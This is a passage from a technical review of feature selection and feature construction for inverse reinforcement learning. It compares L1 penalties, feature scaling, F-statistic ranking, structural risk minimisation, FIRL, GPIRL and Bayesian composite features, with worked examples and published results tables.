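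Mehrdad and colleagues set the L1 coefficient to 10⁻⁶ and the squared coefficient to 10⁻² in their tests with a point moving around obstacles, so the L1 term has the stronger effect only on changes smaller than 0.0001. Removing both penalties from the full method made some paths collide with obstacles, but they did not remove the L1 term alone. For a simulated robot arm with 37 features, they left out both penalties and kept each weight between 0 and 1. The arm still reached its target, at a cost about 14% above the optimum under the true weights.

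He, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, learn a linear reward from fraudsters' payment histories at Ant International, a digital payment company. One feature records whether someone switches cards but keeps the same device after a payment is rejected as risky. The researchers use a squared penalty instead of an L1 penalty and clip each weight to a fixed range.

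If the generated trajectories stay fixed, the weight that minimises He and colleagues' loss is the gap between a feature's observed and generated averages divided by the penalty coefficient, up to the clipping limit. Any gap therefore produces a nonzero weight. Replacing their penalty with an L1 penalty would set each weight either to zero or to the limit, as in Ng and Russell's program, because the rest of the loss is linear. To make the reward interpretable, He and colleagues trace each payment's score to individual features, which does not require the reward to use few features.

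### Units decide which feature survives

An L1 penalty increases with the size of a weight, which depends on the units of the feature. Measuring a distance in metres instead of kilometres makes the numbers a thousand times larger, so a weight a thousand times smaller gives the same reward with a thousandth of the penalty.

The effect appears even in the linear program for the chain, where the visit effects are (−2, −1, 3). If the feature for state 1 equals 2 in that state instead of 1, its visit effect doubles to −4 and the zero threshold λ0 rises from 3 to 4. For λ between 3 and 4, the only nonzero weight is then the negative one on state 1. The last nonzero reward as λ increases has changed from "reach state 3" to "avoid state 1", although the expert's behaviour and the set of rewards that explain it are the same. The new reward also leaves an agent in state 3 indifferent between going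 left and staying.

The usual remedy is standardisation, which divides each feature by its standard deviation. Dudík and colleagues give a statistical reason for it. The average of m samples typically differs from the true average by about the standard deviation divided by √m, so a feature that varies more needs a wider tolerance. Setting βⱼ in proportion to the standard deviation of feature j is equivalent to standardising the features and using one penalty for all of them, so the observer has only one constant to tune.

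Standardisation makes the result independent of the original units, but the observer still has to choose which trajectories to compute the standard deviations from. The table shows how far each feature's average in the 25 noisy trips is from its average under the zero reward, after four kinds of scaling. The feature with the largest gap is the last to have its weight reach zero as the penalty rises.

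| Scaling | Gap for state 1 | Gap for state 2 | Gap for state 3 | Last surviving reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.39 | Avoid state 1 |
| Divide by range | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.39 | Reach state 3 |
| Divide by standard deviation in the expert's trips | 1.06 | 1.07 | 0.81 | Visit state 2 |
| Divide by standard deviation in random trips | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.90 | Reach state 3 |

The third row gives the worst answer. Under a reward for visiting state 2, three of the four trips are equally good, and "always right" would not even be optimal on the original chain. The feature keeps a nonzero weight because the expert visited state 2 in 24 of the 25 trips, so the feature barely varied and dividing by its small standard deviation inflated its values.

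Standardising on the expert's data assumes that a feature's variation reflects its natural scale, but an expert who cares about a feature may deliberately keep it steady. For a flawless expert on the chain, all three standard deviations are zero, so the features cannot be divided by them. Adding a small amount to each variance, as in the bound that Dudík and colleagues prove, would prevent this division by zero.

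Scaling needs particular care for features that are either 0 or 1, such as those marking individual states. *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression* (Larsson, 2025) shows that the proportion of ones affects the coefficients in penalised regression. With an L1 penalty, dividing these features by their variance instead of their standard deviation reduces this effect but makes the estimates more variable. These results are for regression, so they are a reason for caution in reward learning but don't establish a rule for it. If all the features already share a meaningful unit, such as money or minutes, it may be better to leave them unscaled.

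It is also risky to judge a feature's importance by the size of its weight, because that size depends on the feature's units. In the study of people reaching across a table, some of the largest weights were on distances from the reaching person's pelvis. Mainprice and colleagues note that these weights hardly affected the predicted motion, because people move their pelvis much less than their arm.

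### Correlated features

When two features carry nearly the same information, an L1 penalty tends to keep one and drop the other, often for reasons unrelated to the expert. Suppose the observer of the 25 trips adds a feature that counts left moves. In every two-move trip from state 1, this count equals the number of visits to state 1. At a penalty of 0.2, the observer can put the weight of −0.85 on either feature, or split it between them in any proportion, without changing the likelihood or the total penalty.

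The solver's choice among these solutions is arbitrary, but it affects predictions. An agent that starts in state 3 and dislikes state 1 can move left once without losing reward, while an agent that dislikes left moves would prefer not to move left at all. If the observer had recorded one of the features in slightly smaller units, making its values 1% larger, the penalty would put all the weight on that feature.

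Dudík and colleagues note that exact ties occur only when features are linearly dependent. When features are similar but not linearly dependent, the solution is unique, but replacing a few recordings can change which feature is kept. Adding a squared penalty removes exact ties because it divides the weight equally between identical features, so both remain in the reward.

Features that oppose each other cause a related problem. In the point-mass task, one feature penalises distance from the goal and another penalises large state values, which draws the point back towards its start. Mehrdad and colleagues found that an earlier path-integral method, run without their regularisation, did not lower the second weight enough to prevent this. They say that regularisation is especially useful when features oppose each other.

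An observer can check whether a feature was selected arbitrarily by removing it and refitting the model. If another feature takes its place and the likelihood barely changes, the recordings don't show which of the two the expert cares about, so reporting both as alternatives is more accurate.

### Shrinkage and refitting

The penalty also shrinks the weights it doesn't set to zero. In the chain, a penalty of 0.2 shrinks the weight on state 1 from −1.39 to −0.85. The model then understates the expert's consistency, predicting left moves 30% of the time when the expert made them 20% of the time.

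A common remedy is to use the penalty only to select features. The observer keeps only the features with nonzero weights and refits the model without a penalty. For the chain, this restores the weight of −1.39 and the correct share of left moves. *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (2024) also separates the two steps, choosing features by another method and then fitting their weights by unpenalised maximum-entropy learning.

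The refitted model matches the averages of the surviving features exactly but does not limit the error in the others, so a dropped feature that was within its tolerance before refitting may now be outside it. The observer should therefore compare the predicted and observed averages of the dropped features again. In the chain, they all match, but only because the recorded trips happen to fit a reward on state 1 alone.

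Refitting can also bring back infinite weights. If the expert never goes left, a penalty of 0.2 gives state 1 a weight of about −2.20, but the unpenalised fit has no finite solution. A small squared penalty in the second fit keeps the weight finite. The strength of this squared penalty determines how large the weight is, so the observer should choose that strength using recordings that were not used to select the features.

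## Selecting features from a candidate list

An L1 penalty selects features while it fits their weights. Choosing a short list first can save computation when there are hundreds of candidates and every change of weights requires training a new policy. Guyon and Elisseeff (2003), in *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*, name three aims of selection: better predictions, predictors that use fewer resources, and a better understanding of the process behind the data. The third is the hardest to achieve and matters most to an observer who wants to know what the expert wants.

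### Ranking polynomial features

In *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki (2024) start from a list that requires no knowledge of the task. It contains every state variable and every product of two of them, including squares. With d state variables, there are d + d(d + 1)/2 candidates, or 27 when d is 6. A maximum-entropy fit matches the average of every feature it uses, so a fit with the whole list would reproduce the mean and covariance of the states the expert visits. A fit with a subset gives a simpler reward but may not reproduce all of these statistics.

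They turn selection into a regression problem. In the maximum-entropy model, the log-probability of a trajectory is its total reward minus a constant, so an estimate of the log-probability can stand in for the unknown reward. The procedure is:

1. Estimate how often the expert visits each region of the state space, by placing a small bell curve on every recorded state and averaging the curves.
2. Label each trajectory with the sum of the log-densities of its states.
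3. Add up each candidate feature over each trajectory.
4. For each feature separately, compute an F-statistic between these totals and the labels, and keep the features with the highest values.
5. Starting from random weights, train a policy on the current reward, compare its feature averages with the expert's, adjust the weights and repeat.

For a single feature and N trajectories, the F-statistic is (N − 2)ρ²/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the feature and the labels. Ranking by F therefore gives the same order as ranking by the absolute correlation. Step 5 of the published algorithm moves the weights the wrong way, because it subtracts the difference (the expert's averages minus the policy's) instead of adding it.

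Step 2 treats the states in a trajectory as independent, which can distort the labels. In the 25 noisy trips on the three-state chain, 20% of the visits are to state 1, 48% to state 2 and 32% to state 3. The labels then equal total rewards under state rewards of (−1.61, −0.73, −1.14), with state 2 the highest. The expert passes through state 2 on the way to state 3, but the method treats these frequent visits as evidence of high reward.

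The same group's *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* corrects the sign and improves the labels. It estimates the probability of each state given the one before:

log P(trajectory) = log P(s₁) + Σₜ [log P(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) − log P(sₜ)].

On the chain, the expert goes right 80% of the time from both state 1 and state 2. With exact transition frequencies, each visit to state 1 lowers the label by 1.39, which matches the maximum-likelihood reward (−1.39, 0, 0). When actions have uncertain outcomes, however, a transition can be rare by chance, so the labels reflect both chance and the expert's preferences. An unusual starting state also lowers the label, whatever the expert does next.

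The later method adds products of three state variables, which brings the list to 1,139 candidates for a robot with 17 state variables. It also adds trajectories from a barely trained policy and gives them random labels from the lowest tenth of the expert's range. Adding these trajectories favours features that separate skilled from unskilled behaviour, whereas the expert's recordings alone show only which skilled trajectories are typical.

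### Results on simulated control tasks

Baimukashev and colleagues tested the first method on three standard tasks: swinging up a pendulum, balancing a pole on a cart, and raising the tip of a two-link arm called Acrobot. The expert, a policy trained on the true reward, supplied 100 or 200 trajectories per task. The table gives the average true reward earned by policies trained on each learned reward.

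| Features used | Pendulum | CartPole | Acrobot |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variables only | −468 | 8 | −500 |
| Random subset | −847 | 8 | −500 |
| Hand-picked | −214 | 93 | −500 |
| All candidates | −221 | 115 | −132 |
| Highest-ranked candidates | −217 | 455 | −135 |
| Benchmark trained on the true reward | −157 | 500 | −74 |

Selecting features clearly improved the score only on CartPole. On the other two tasks, using the full list scored about as well, although the selected features brought the distribution of visited states closer to the expert's.

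The later method was tested on four simulated robots that have to move forward. The methods it was compared with include two adversarial ones, GAIL and AIRL, which train a neural network to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the learner's.

| Task | State variables | Terms kept | State variables only | Hand-picked | Highest-ranked | Better adversarial method | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
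| Hopper | 11 | 10 | 1,222 | 975 | 2,110 | 1,289 | 2,901 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 16 | 1,157 | 1,233 | 3,108 | 1,856 | 4,242 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 12 | 4,923 | 4,991 | 5,514 | 5,264 | 6,806 |
| Ant | 27 | 20 | 1,681 | 1,095 | 2,236 | −389 | 1,970 |

The selected rewards have fewer weights than the rewards built from state variables alone, so their advantage comes from better terms rather than more of them. They also beat random subsets of the candidates by a wide margin, so the ranking is informative. The adversarial rewards have 609 parameters, and the group suggests that they needed more data than the 100 to 150 trajectories available.

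Ranking the features takes one pass through the list. Most of the computation goes into fitting the weights afterwards, which took 100 rounds of policy training per task in the first paper and 50 in the second. At the listed million simulation steps per round, training in the second paper comes to 50 million steps for each robot.

The published reward for HalfCheetah shows that the ranking tends to keep several terms with the same variable. Six of its 12 terms contain the forward velocity s8, and two of those have weights of only −0.03 and −0.06. The group reads the negative weight on s16, the angular velocity of a joint, as a penalty on joint movement. But s16 appears only multiplied by s8, so the term raises the reward when the two variables have opposite signs. Products of variables like this are easy to misread, even though a short formula is easier to inspect than a neural network.

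### Two copies and a missing feature

The following example shows two well-known weaknesses of ranking features one at a time. A taxi driver chooses among four trips, each with a fare of 10, and an observer records ten choices.

| Trip | Passengers | Fares | Tolls | Times recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 20 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The reward 1.39 × (passengers − tolls) reproduces these frequencies exactly. It gives A and C the same value and makes each four times as likely as B or D. Suppose the observer knows the log-probabilities and wants to keep two features. The F-statistic is 5.12 for passengers, 5.12 for fares and 0 for tolls, so an observer who follows this ranking keeps passengers and fares, which carry the same information, and drops tolls.

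Tolls score zero because the trips with tolls also have more passengers, and the two effects cancel. Without tolls, the best maximum-entropy fit gives B and C the same probability, 23%, although the driver chose C four times as often as B. *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* acknowledges that the ranking ignores interactions and leaves them to the later step that fits the weights. That step can only assign weights to the selected features, which do not include tolls here.

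An L1-penalised likelihood can recover them. In this example, fares are counted in tens, so they equal the number of passengers, and the penalty is β per unit of absolute weight on every feature. Above β = 0.3, all weights are zero. Between 0.1 and 0.3, the only nonzero weight is on passengers, fares or a mix of the two. As that weight grows, the model predicts too many toll trips, and below 0.1 the mismatch is large enough to give tolls a negative weight. At β = 0.05, the weights are 0.85 for passengers and fares combined and −0.65 for tolls. Simple ranking would also put the first feature to enter on top, but the penalised fit reassesses every other feature once the first is in the model.

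Statisticians have studied the same problem in regression. Dutta and Roy's *A note on marginal correlation based screening* (2017) constructs a case where a feature with a true weight of −0.8 has zero correlation with the outcome, while a neighbouring feature with a true weight of zero is correlated with it. Keeping the half of the features most correlated with the outcome dropped the relevant feature in 44% to 62% of simulations, about as often as random selection would, and more data did not help. In a harder case with 100 samples and 10,000 features, ranking by correlation missed each of four relevant features at least 97% of the time. *Variable Selection Using Relative Importance Rankings* (2025) gives the same warning about correlated predictors.

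Fan and Lv (2008), in *Sure Independence Screening for Ultra-High Dimensional Feature Space*, proved that ranking by correlation keeps all the important features with high probability under conditions that exclude such cases. To handle these cases, they proposed selecting a few features, subtracting what those features predict, and ranking the remaining features against what is left. In the taxi example, after subtracting what passengers predict, fares have no correlation with the remainder and tolls have a correlation of −0.62, so the second round picks tolls.

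An L1 penalty can fail in the same cases as ranking. Fan and Lv simulated an outcome with four real features, one of them uncorrelated with the outcome, and let each method keep one fewer feature than there were samples. With 100 candidates and 70 samples, ranking kept all four real features in 74% of runs, and the lasso, which is L1-penalised regression, kept them in 92%. With 1,000 candidates, neither method kept all four in any run, while the repeated ranking did in every run. The robot experiments are similar in size, with 100 to 150 expert trajectories and hundreds or thousands of candidates.

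### Charging for the size of the feature set

*Model Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Structural Risk Minimization* (Qu, He and colleagues, 2023) compares whole sets of features. It scores each set by how poorly its best reward fits the expert's behavior, plus a penalty for how flexible the set is.

Qu and colleagues measure misfit without planning. If the expert's policy is optimal for a reward, no small change to the policy's parameters can raise its return, so the gradient of the return with respect to those parameters is zero. They estimate this gradient from each of M recorded trajectories and look for the reward weights that minimize its average length. They need a formula for the expert's policy, but can estimate its parameters from the trajectories.

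A zero gradient is necessary for optimality but does not guarantee it. The zero reward always has a zero gradient, so the method excludes it by requiring non-negative weights that sum to 1. A feature that the expert's actions can't influence, such as the weather in a driving task, also has an expected gradient of zero. With enough data it would appear to fit perfectly, so an observer should leave such features off the list.

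The charge comes from Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely the rewards in a set can follow a random sequence of +1s and −1s. A set that can follow noise can also fit accidents in the recordings. For a linear reward with q features, the complexity at time step k is at most

(B/√M) × [Φ₁(k) + … + Φ_q(k)],

where B is the largest allowed size of a weight, here 1, and Φₚ(k) is the largest size of feature p at that step. The total charge is

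2L Σₜ Σ_{k≥t} γ^{k−t} Gₜ [Φ₁(k) + … + Φ_q(k)]/√M.

Here Gₜ measures how strongly the expert's action at step t depends on the policy's parameters, and L is 1 when the misfit is the length of the gradient. Every feature in the set adds to the penalty, even if its weight is zero, whereas an L1 penalty depends on the size of the weights.

The published bound is looser than it needs to be. Its complexity term grows with the sum of all the feature sizes. When non-negative weights sum to 1, the standard bound for scalar features grows only with the largest feature size times √(2 ln q), where q is the number of features. Going from 10 to 100 equally large features multiplies the published term by 10 but the tighter one by only about 1.4. Using the tighter term would therefore lead to larger sets being selected more often.

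Qu and colleagues tested the method on a linear system with a quadratic reward. They offered it five nested sets:

1. the state and action variables
2. these plus products of two state variables
3. the second set plus products of two action variables
4. the third set plus products of three state variables
5. the fourth set plus products of three action variables.

The true reward requires the third feature set. With 1,000 trajectories, that set had the best average score over 50 trials, though individual trials occasionally selected a smaller one. Smaller samples favour simpler sets because the complexity penalty shrinks with the square root of the sample size, √M.

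This test is favourable because one of the five sets fits the true reward closely. The chosen set still contains linear terms that the true reward doesn't use, and the method can remove them only if it is also offered a smaller set without them. Offering every possible subset would solve this but is impractical for long lists.

### Comparison with an L1 penalty

| | Ranking by F-statistic | Structural risk minimisation | L1-penalised likelihood |
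|---|---|---|---|
| Judges features | One at a time | In predefined sets | Jointly |
| Treatment of copies | Tends to keep both | Charges for both, but can drop one only if a set without it is available | Gains nothing from the second, and may choose between them arbitrarily |
| Policies to train during selection | None | None | Usually one per weight update, for each penalty tried |
| Number kept depends on | The observer's cutoff | Misfit, charge and amount of data | The penalty β |

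Trying ten values of β with 50 updates each would mean training 500 policies, although starting each fit from the previous weights should reduce the number. Some L1-penalised methods avoid this repeated training. Ng and Russell's linear program needs no repeated planning when the transitions are known, and Boularias and colleagues reweight trajectories they have already sampled.

An observer could also apply the lasso to the trajectory labels, which would judge features jointly without training any policies. The group behind the robot experiments rejects ordinary regression because it overfits when candidates outnumber trajectories, and calls repeated elimination of features too demanding. But the lasso is designed for long lists of candidates, and the observer would compute the table of labels and feature totals only once. Regressions on a few hundred rows take little computation compared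 with 50 million simulation steps. Neither of the group's papers tests the lasso or any other L1 penalty, so their results don't show that ranking is better.

*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) keeps the joint approach but changes the penalty. It studies rewards that change over time and arranges the reward as a matrix with one column per time step, so the number of features the reward needs is the matrix's rank. It then minimises the nuclear norm, the L1 norm of the matrix's singular values, subject to the reward reproducing the expert's policy. A copy of a feature does not increase the rank, so this approach eliminates redundancy.

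On a 5×5 grid with two true features, the resulting reward transferred to two altered grids better than the rewards from two earlier methods. However, many pairs of features describe the same matrix, so Shehab and colleagues had to align their pair with the true one before comparing them. Someone observing a real expert could not do this alignment.

### Predicting behaviour is not the same as valuing something

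Even a perfect selection method can show only that a feature helps predict what the expert did. In the taxi example, the driver may care about money or about serving people, and the ten trips are consistent with both motives because every passenger pays the same fare. A free ride for a friend would distinguish them. The true HalfCheetah reward depends on distance travelled and the force applied at the joints, but the state variables include neither, so the learned reward uses forward velocity as a substitute for distance.

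A substitute can work well until a policy optimises it. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) examines rewards learned from comparisons between trajectories. These rewards looked close to the true ones on the training data, but policies trained on them misbehaved. Irrelevant features made this more likely, and removing them solved some of the problems. The HalfCheetah reward's correlation of 0.78 with the true reward on the expert's trajectories is therefore weak evidence by itself. The score of the policy trained on that reward is better evidence, at least in the environment where the group tested the policy.

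The observer needs information from outside the recordings to learn what the expert values. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) gets it from spoken-style instructions such as "Stay away from the laptop". A language model uses the instruction to mark which of 19 state variables matter. Training then penalises any change in the reward when random noise alters a variable marked irrelevant. If the reward were linear in those variables and the noise uniform between 0 and 1, the average penalty per state would be half the absolute weight on each irrelevant variable, which is an L1 penalty on only the features that the instruction rules out.

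Hwang and colleagues tested this on a robot arm handing over a mug, with simulated users who had different preferences about distances and the mug's angle. A method that used the instruction without a mask needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to perform comparably. Deleting the variables marked irrelevant worked well with perfect masks but poorly with the language model's. With clear instructions, the language model identified every relevant variable but also marked some irrelevant ones as relevant. With vague instructions such as "Stay away", it missed about 9% of the relevant variables. Under a penalty, the learner can still give those variables weight if the demonstrations support it, which is impossible once they are deleted.

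## Constructing features when no adequate list exists

Feature selection works only if the list contains the right features. If it doesn't, a reward that is simple in the expert's terms may need many nonzero weights, or may be impossible to express with any weights.

Suppose a driver on a three-lane highway can travel at four speeds, and the observer also records the distance to the nearest police car, from 0 to 5 car lengths. This gives 4 × 3 × 6 = 72 states. The driver dislikes driving at speed 3 or 4 within two car lengths of a police car and cares about nothing else. If each state has its own feature, the reward has 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 nonzero weights, each −1, so their L1 norm is 18. With the single feature "fast and near a police car", one weight of −1 gives the same reward.

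A short feature list cannot represent some preferences. Suppose a driver likes going fast on an open road but not beside a police car, and the list includes "fast" and "near a police car" only as separate features. In a weighted sum, speeding up changes the reward by the same amount wherever the police are, so no weights can represent this preference, with or without an L1 penalty.

Listing every combination is rarely practical because it takes too much computation. A combination can require, forbid or ignore each yes/no feature, so M features give 3^M combinations, and 31 features give about 600 trillion. The statistical effect is modest. Under the formula that Dudík and colleagues use for the penalty, going from 31 features to all their combinations widens the tolerance by a factor of only 2.3.

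If any function of the state can be a feature, every nonzero reward needs just one weight, on a feature equal to the reward itself. Counting weights is therefore informative only if the observer also limits how complicated each feature can be.

### Growing features with a regression tree

Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010), in *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build combinations as they are needed. The observer supplies a long list of yes/no features, and the method, called FIRL, alternates between two steps:

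1. Find a reward, with a separate number for each state, that makes the expert's recorded actions optimal. Among such rewards, choose the one that varies least within the current groups of states. At the start, all states form one group.
2. Fit a regression tree to this reward. Each branch of the tree asks about one supplied feature, and the states that give the same answers end up in the same leaf. Stop splitting a leaf when replacing its rewards with their average still leaves the recorded actions optimal.

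The leaves become the groups for the next round. Each leaf is a combination of answers, such as "fast, and near a police car", and serves as one feature of the reward.

The three-state chain shows both steps. Suppose the observer supplies the features "in state 1" and "in state 3" and requires a margin of at least 1 in every state. In the first round, the reward that varies least is about (−0.67, −0.17, 0.83). Separating state 3 from the rest leaves less variation within the groups than separating state 1, so the tree splits on "in state 3" first. Averaging within the two leaves gives (−0.42, −0.42, 0.83). Going right is still the best action in every state under this reward, so the tree stops splitting. In the second round, (0, 0, 2) meets the margins and is constant within each leaf, so the features no longer change.

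On the same problem, the hard-margin L1 program returned (−0.5, 0, 1), which adds an unsupported preference for state 2 over state 1. The tree avoids this because it limits the number of groups instead of the total size of the reward.

The tree has two weaknesses. Each state belongs to exactly one leaf, so the number of leaves can double with each independent preference. Three such preferences need three weights in a weighted sum but up to eight leaves in a tree. The method also treats every recorded action as optimal. If the observer of the chain mistakenly records a left move in state 3, no single split gives all three moves a positive margin. The tree then needs a separate leaf for every state, which is no simpler than having no features.

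### The highway experiment

Levine and colleagues tested the method on a simulated highway with two experts who like to drive fast. The "lawful" expert avoids speeding in the right lane, and the "outlaw" avoids speeding near police cars. A speed of 1 matches the surrounding traffic, and the maximum is 4.

"Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning" compared FIRL with Abbeel and Ng's method and with maximum margin planning (MMP), which learns a weight for every supplied feature. It also tested MMPBoost, which adds features by training decision trees to distinguish the expert's path from the path that the current reward favours. Two variants of MMPBoost each started with a single feature, one marking speed 1 and the other marking the middle lane, and could add others only through the trees.

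| Method | Lawful: actions mispredicted | Lawful: distance from expert's feature expectations | Lawful: average speed | Outlaw: actions mispredicted | Outlaw: distance from expert's feature expectations | Outlaw: average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0% | 0 | 2.410 | 0% | 0 | 2.375 |
| FIRL | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.314 | 24.2% | 0.027 | 2.376 |
| MMPBoost, speed feature first | 24.1% | 0.088 | 2.410 | 24.8% | 0.073 | 2.538 |
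| MMPBoost, lane feature first | 25.6% | 0.086 | 1.503 | 25.6% | 0.067 | 1.795 |
| MMPBoost | 27.2% | 0.113 | 1.068 | 26.7% | 0.090 | 1.056 |
| MMP | 27.0% | 0.111 | 1.068 | 27.2% | 0.096 | 1.056 |
| Abbeel and Ng | 38.6% | 0.202 | 1.054 | 39.3% | 0.164 | 1.055 |
| Random | 42.7% | 0.220 | 1.053 | 41.4% | 0.184 | 1.053 |

The share of mispredicted actions hardly separates good drivers from bad ones. MMP's misprediction rate for the lawful expert is only about four percentage points higher than FIRL's, yet its driver soon slows to the speed of traffic. Average speed can mislead too. The MMPBoost variant that started with the speed feature matches the lawful expert's average exactly, but Levine and colleagues found in the videos that it sometimes speeds in the right lane. The version trained on the outlaw expert often speeds near police cars.

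They attribute the failure of ordinary MMPBoost to the many irrelevant features, because the method can add features but not discard them. They also suggest that two paths give its trees too little data to learn from, whereas FIRL's first step uses every state.

None of the methods in this table uses an L1 penalty, so the results don't show whether selecting from the original features would have been enough.

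### Relevance weights

Levine, Popović and Koltun (2011) made that comparison a year later in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*. They tested a maximum-entropy method with a Laplace prior on its weights, which is equivalent to an L1 penalty, against FIRL and a new method, GPIRL, that doesn't build explicit combinations of features.

GPIRL models the reward as a Gaussian process, which assumes that states with similar features have similar rewards. The assumed covariance between the rewards of states i and j is

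b × exp(−½ Σₖ ℓₖ(xᵢₖ − xⱼₖ)²),

where xᵢₖ is the value of feature k in state i, b sets the overall variance, and ℓₖ ≥ 0 is the relevance weight of feature k. (The published formula also includes a small noise term.) If ℓₖ is zero, the feature has no effect on the reward. If ℓₖ is 4, a difference of 1 in that feature reduces the correlation between two rewards to about 0.14. A high relevance weight therefore means that the reward can change quickly with the feature, but not whether the expert likes or dislikes it.

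To make these weights sparse, the method subtracts Σₖ log(ℓₖ + 1) from the log-likelihood. Near zero, this penalty behaves like an L1 penalty, but it grows more slowly as a weight increases. Raising a weight from 0 to 1 adds 0.69 to the penalty, while raising it from 10 to 11 adds only 0.09. The weights of relevant features therefore shrink less than under an L1 penalty. However, the problem is no longer convex, and the method needed several random restarts to find good solutions consistently.

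The main test was a 32×32 grid scattered with coloured objects. The reward was positive within three squares of one colour and two squares of another, negative near only the first, and zero elsewhere. The other colours had no effect on the reward. With 16 or more demonstrations of eight steps each, the rewards GPIRL learned produced policies about as good as those from the true reward, including on new grids with the objects in different places.

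The L1 penalty improved the maximum-entropy method but couldn't make up for its limited set of features. In Choi and Kim's later version of this grid, the reward is 1 near both colours, −2 near the first alone and 0 near the second alone. A weighted sum of the colour features can't represent this reward, because the second colour would have to add 3 when the first is nearby and 0 when it isn't.

FIRL could express the reward but did worse than GPIRL, probably because the demonstrations contained mistakes. It learned an overly complicated reward under which those mistakes would have been optimal.

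On a highway with police cars, the methods using yes/no features did nearly as well as GPIRL on the original road but much worse on new ones. Levine and colleagues say they chose tasks that would be hard for weighted sums. They expect ordinary maximum-entropy learning to perform about as well as GPIRL when the observer already has suitable features.

### Composite features with a Bayesian prior

GPIRL shows which features are relevant but doesn't express the reward as a short list of terms. *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2013) returned to explicit combinations of features and allowed several to apply in the same state.

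Their method puts a prior probability on every possible set of combinations. One part of the prior, the Indian buffet process, favours sets with few combinations without fixing the number in advance. A second part favours combinations that use few of the supplied features. The method then samples sets of combinations and weights, keeping those that fit the expert's behaviour and the prior well. It assumes that the expert is more likely to choose better actions, so it can tolerate the expert's mistakes.

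On the coloured grid, the method learned four features, compared with FIRL's 21:

| Weight | Feature |
|---|---|
| 8.61 | Near colour 1 and near colour 2 |
| −11.53 | Near colour 1 but not near colour 2 |
| −7.29 | Near colour 1, not near colour 2, and less than 9 squares from colour 3 |
| 0.51 | At least 9 squares from colour 3 |

The first two are exactly the combinations in the true reward. The other two involve colour 3, which has no effect on the true reward, so even this short, readable list contains a false preference. Near colour 1 alone, the learned reward is −18.82 if colour 3 is within nine squares and −11.02 otherwise, so the irrelevant colour makes the penalty about 70% larger.

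Choi and Kim's rewards led to better policies than FIRL's on both the grid and the highway. They matched GPIRL's on the grid when the expert was flawless and beat them when the expert made mistakes, but were slightly worse than GPIRL's on the highway.

Choi and Kim also used 500 trips by 10 San Francisco taxis on a network of 20,531 road segments. The observer's features described road type, speed limit, number of lanes and turn angle. The table gives accuracy on trips not used for fitting.

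| Method | Correct turns | Share of distance on the correct roads |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 77.1% | 32.9% |
| Weights based on how often drivers used each feature | 83.8% | 43.4% |
| Maximum entropy with the supplied features | 80.3% | 42.8% |
| Bayesian method with the supplied features | 85.0% | 46.9% |
| Bayesian method with composite features | 86.3% | 48.7% |

The fairest comparison is between the last two rows, where building features adds 1.3 percentage points for turns and 1.8 for distance. Most of the improvement over the shortest path comes from learning weights on the supplied features.

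The method learned nine features, with the largest penalty on hard left turns. Choi and Kim interpret the weights of −0.11 for primary streets and −0.27 for highways as a preference for primary streets. But the features overlap, so a road's total penalty depends on every feature it has. A two-way primary street with two lanes and a limit of 30–40 mph also counts as "neither a highway nor one-way", which brings its total penalty to 0.52. A one-way highway with the same limit and number of lanes has a total penalty of only 0.27.

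Researchers soon moved away from building feature combinations explicitly. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) trained a neural network that learns its own intermediate features. An L1 penalty on the network's final weights does little feature selection by itself, because in common designs training can reduce most of the penalty by scaling up the features and shrinking the weights.

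### Rewards that change as rarely as possible

When the expert's reward changes over time, an observer can look for a simple reward without a list of features. Shehab and colleagues study rewards that change only a few times and rewards that are built from the same few features at all times.

They assume a noisy expert who, at each step t, chooses actions with probabilities πₜ(a|s). The rewards that explain these probabilities exactly have the form

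rₜ(s, a) = log πₜ(a|s) + νₜ(s) − γE[νₜ₊₁(s′)],

where s′ is the next state. The observer can choose any numbers νₜ(s), which become the values of the states, except that the value after the final step is zero. With 25 states and 50 steps, there are 1,250 free numbers. Because the formula is linear in ν, the observer can search for the simplest reward subject only to linear constraints.

To find the fewest changes, one could penalise the sizes of the changes with a variant of the L1 norm. Shehab and colleagues instead give an exact method that works backwards:

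1. Find the earliest step from which a single fixed reward explains all the remaining behaviour. Bisection works here, because a reward that explains a stretch of behaviour also explains any part of it.
2. Mark a change at that step, and repeat the search on the behaviour before it.
3. Stop when a single reward explains everything back to the first step.

This greedy method is optimal because it extends each stretch as far back as possible. No other solution can have an earlier last change, and the same holds for each change before it.

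The proof also has to show that the values chosen for a later stretch don't prevent a fixed reward from explaining an earlier one. The published argument adjusts the reward only at the last step of the earlier stretch, so the reward would no longer be fixed. The result still holds, because the observer can add any function h(s) to all the values in the earlier stretch and h(s) − γE[h(s′)] to its reward. This keeps the reward fixed and the policy unchanged, and it lets the values at the end of the stretch match those chosen for the later one.

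### Why too little data gives too few changes

Shehab and colleagues tested the method on a 5×5 grid with five actions and 50 steps. Each of 10 randomly generated experts had a reward that changed five times, by increasing amounts. The adjusted Rand index compares the recovered stretches with the true ones. It is 1 for perfect agreement and averages 0 for random guesses.

| Data | Changes found | Adjusted Rand index |
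|---|---|---|
| Exact policy | 5.0 | 1.000 |
| 8,000,000 trajectories | 5.0 | 1.000 |
| 4,000,000 | 4.8 | 0.968 |
| 2,000,000 | 4.1 | 0.881 |
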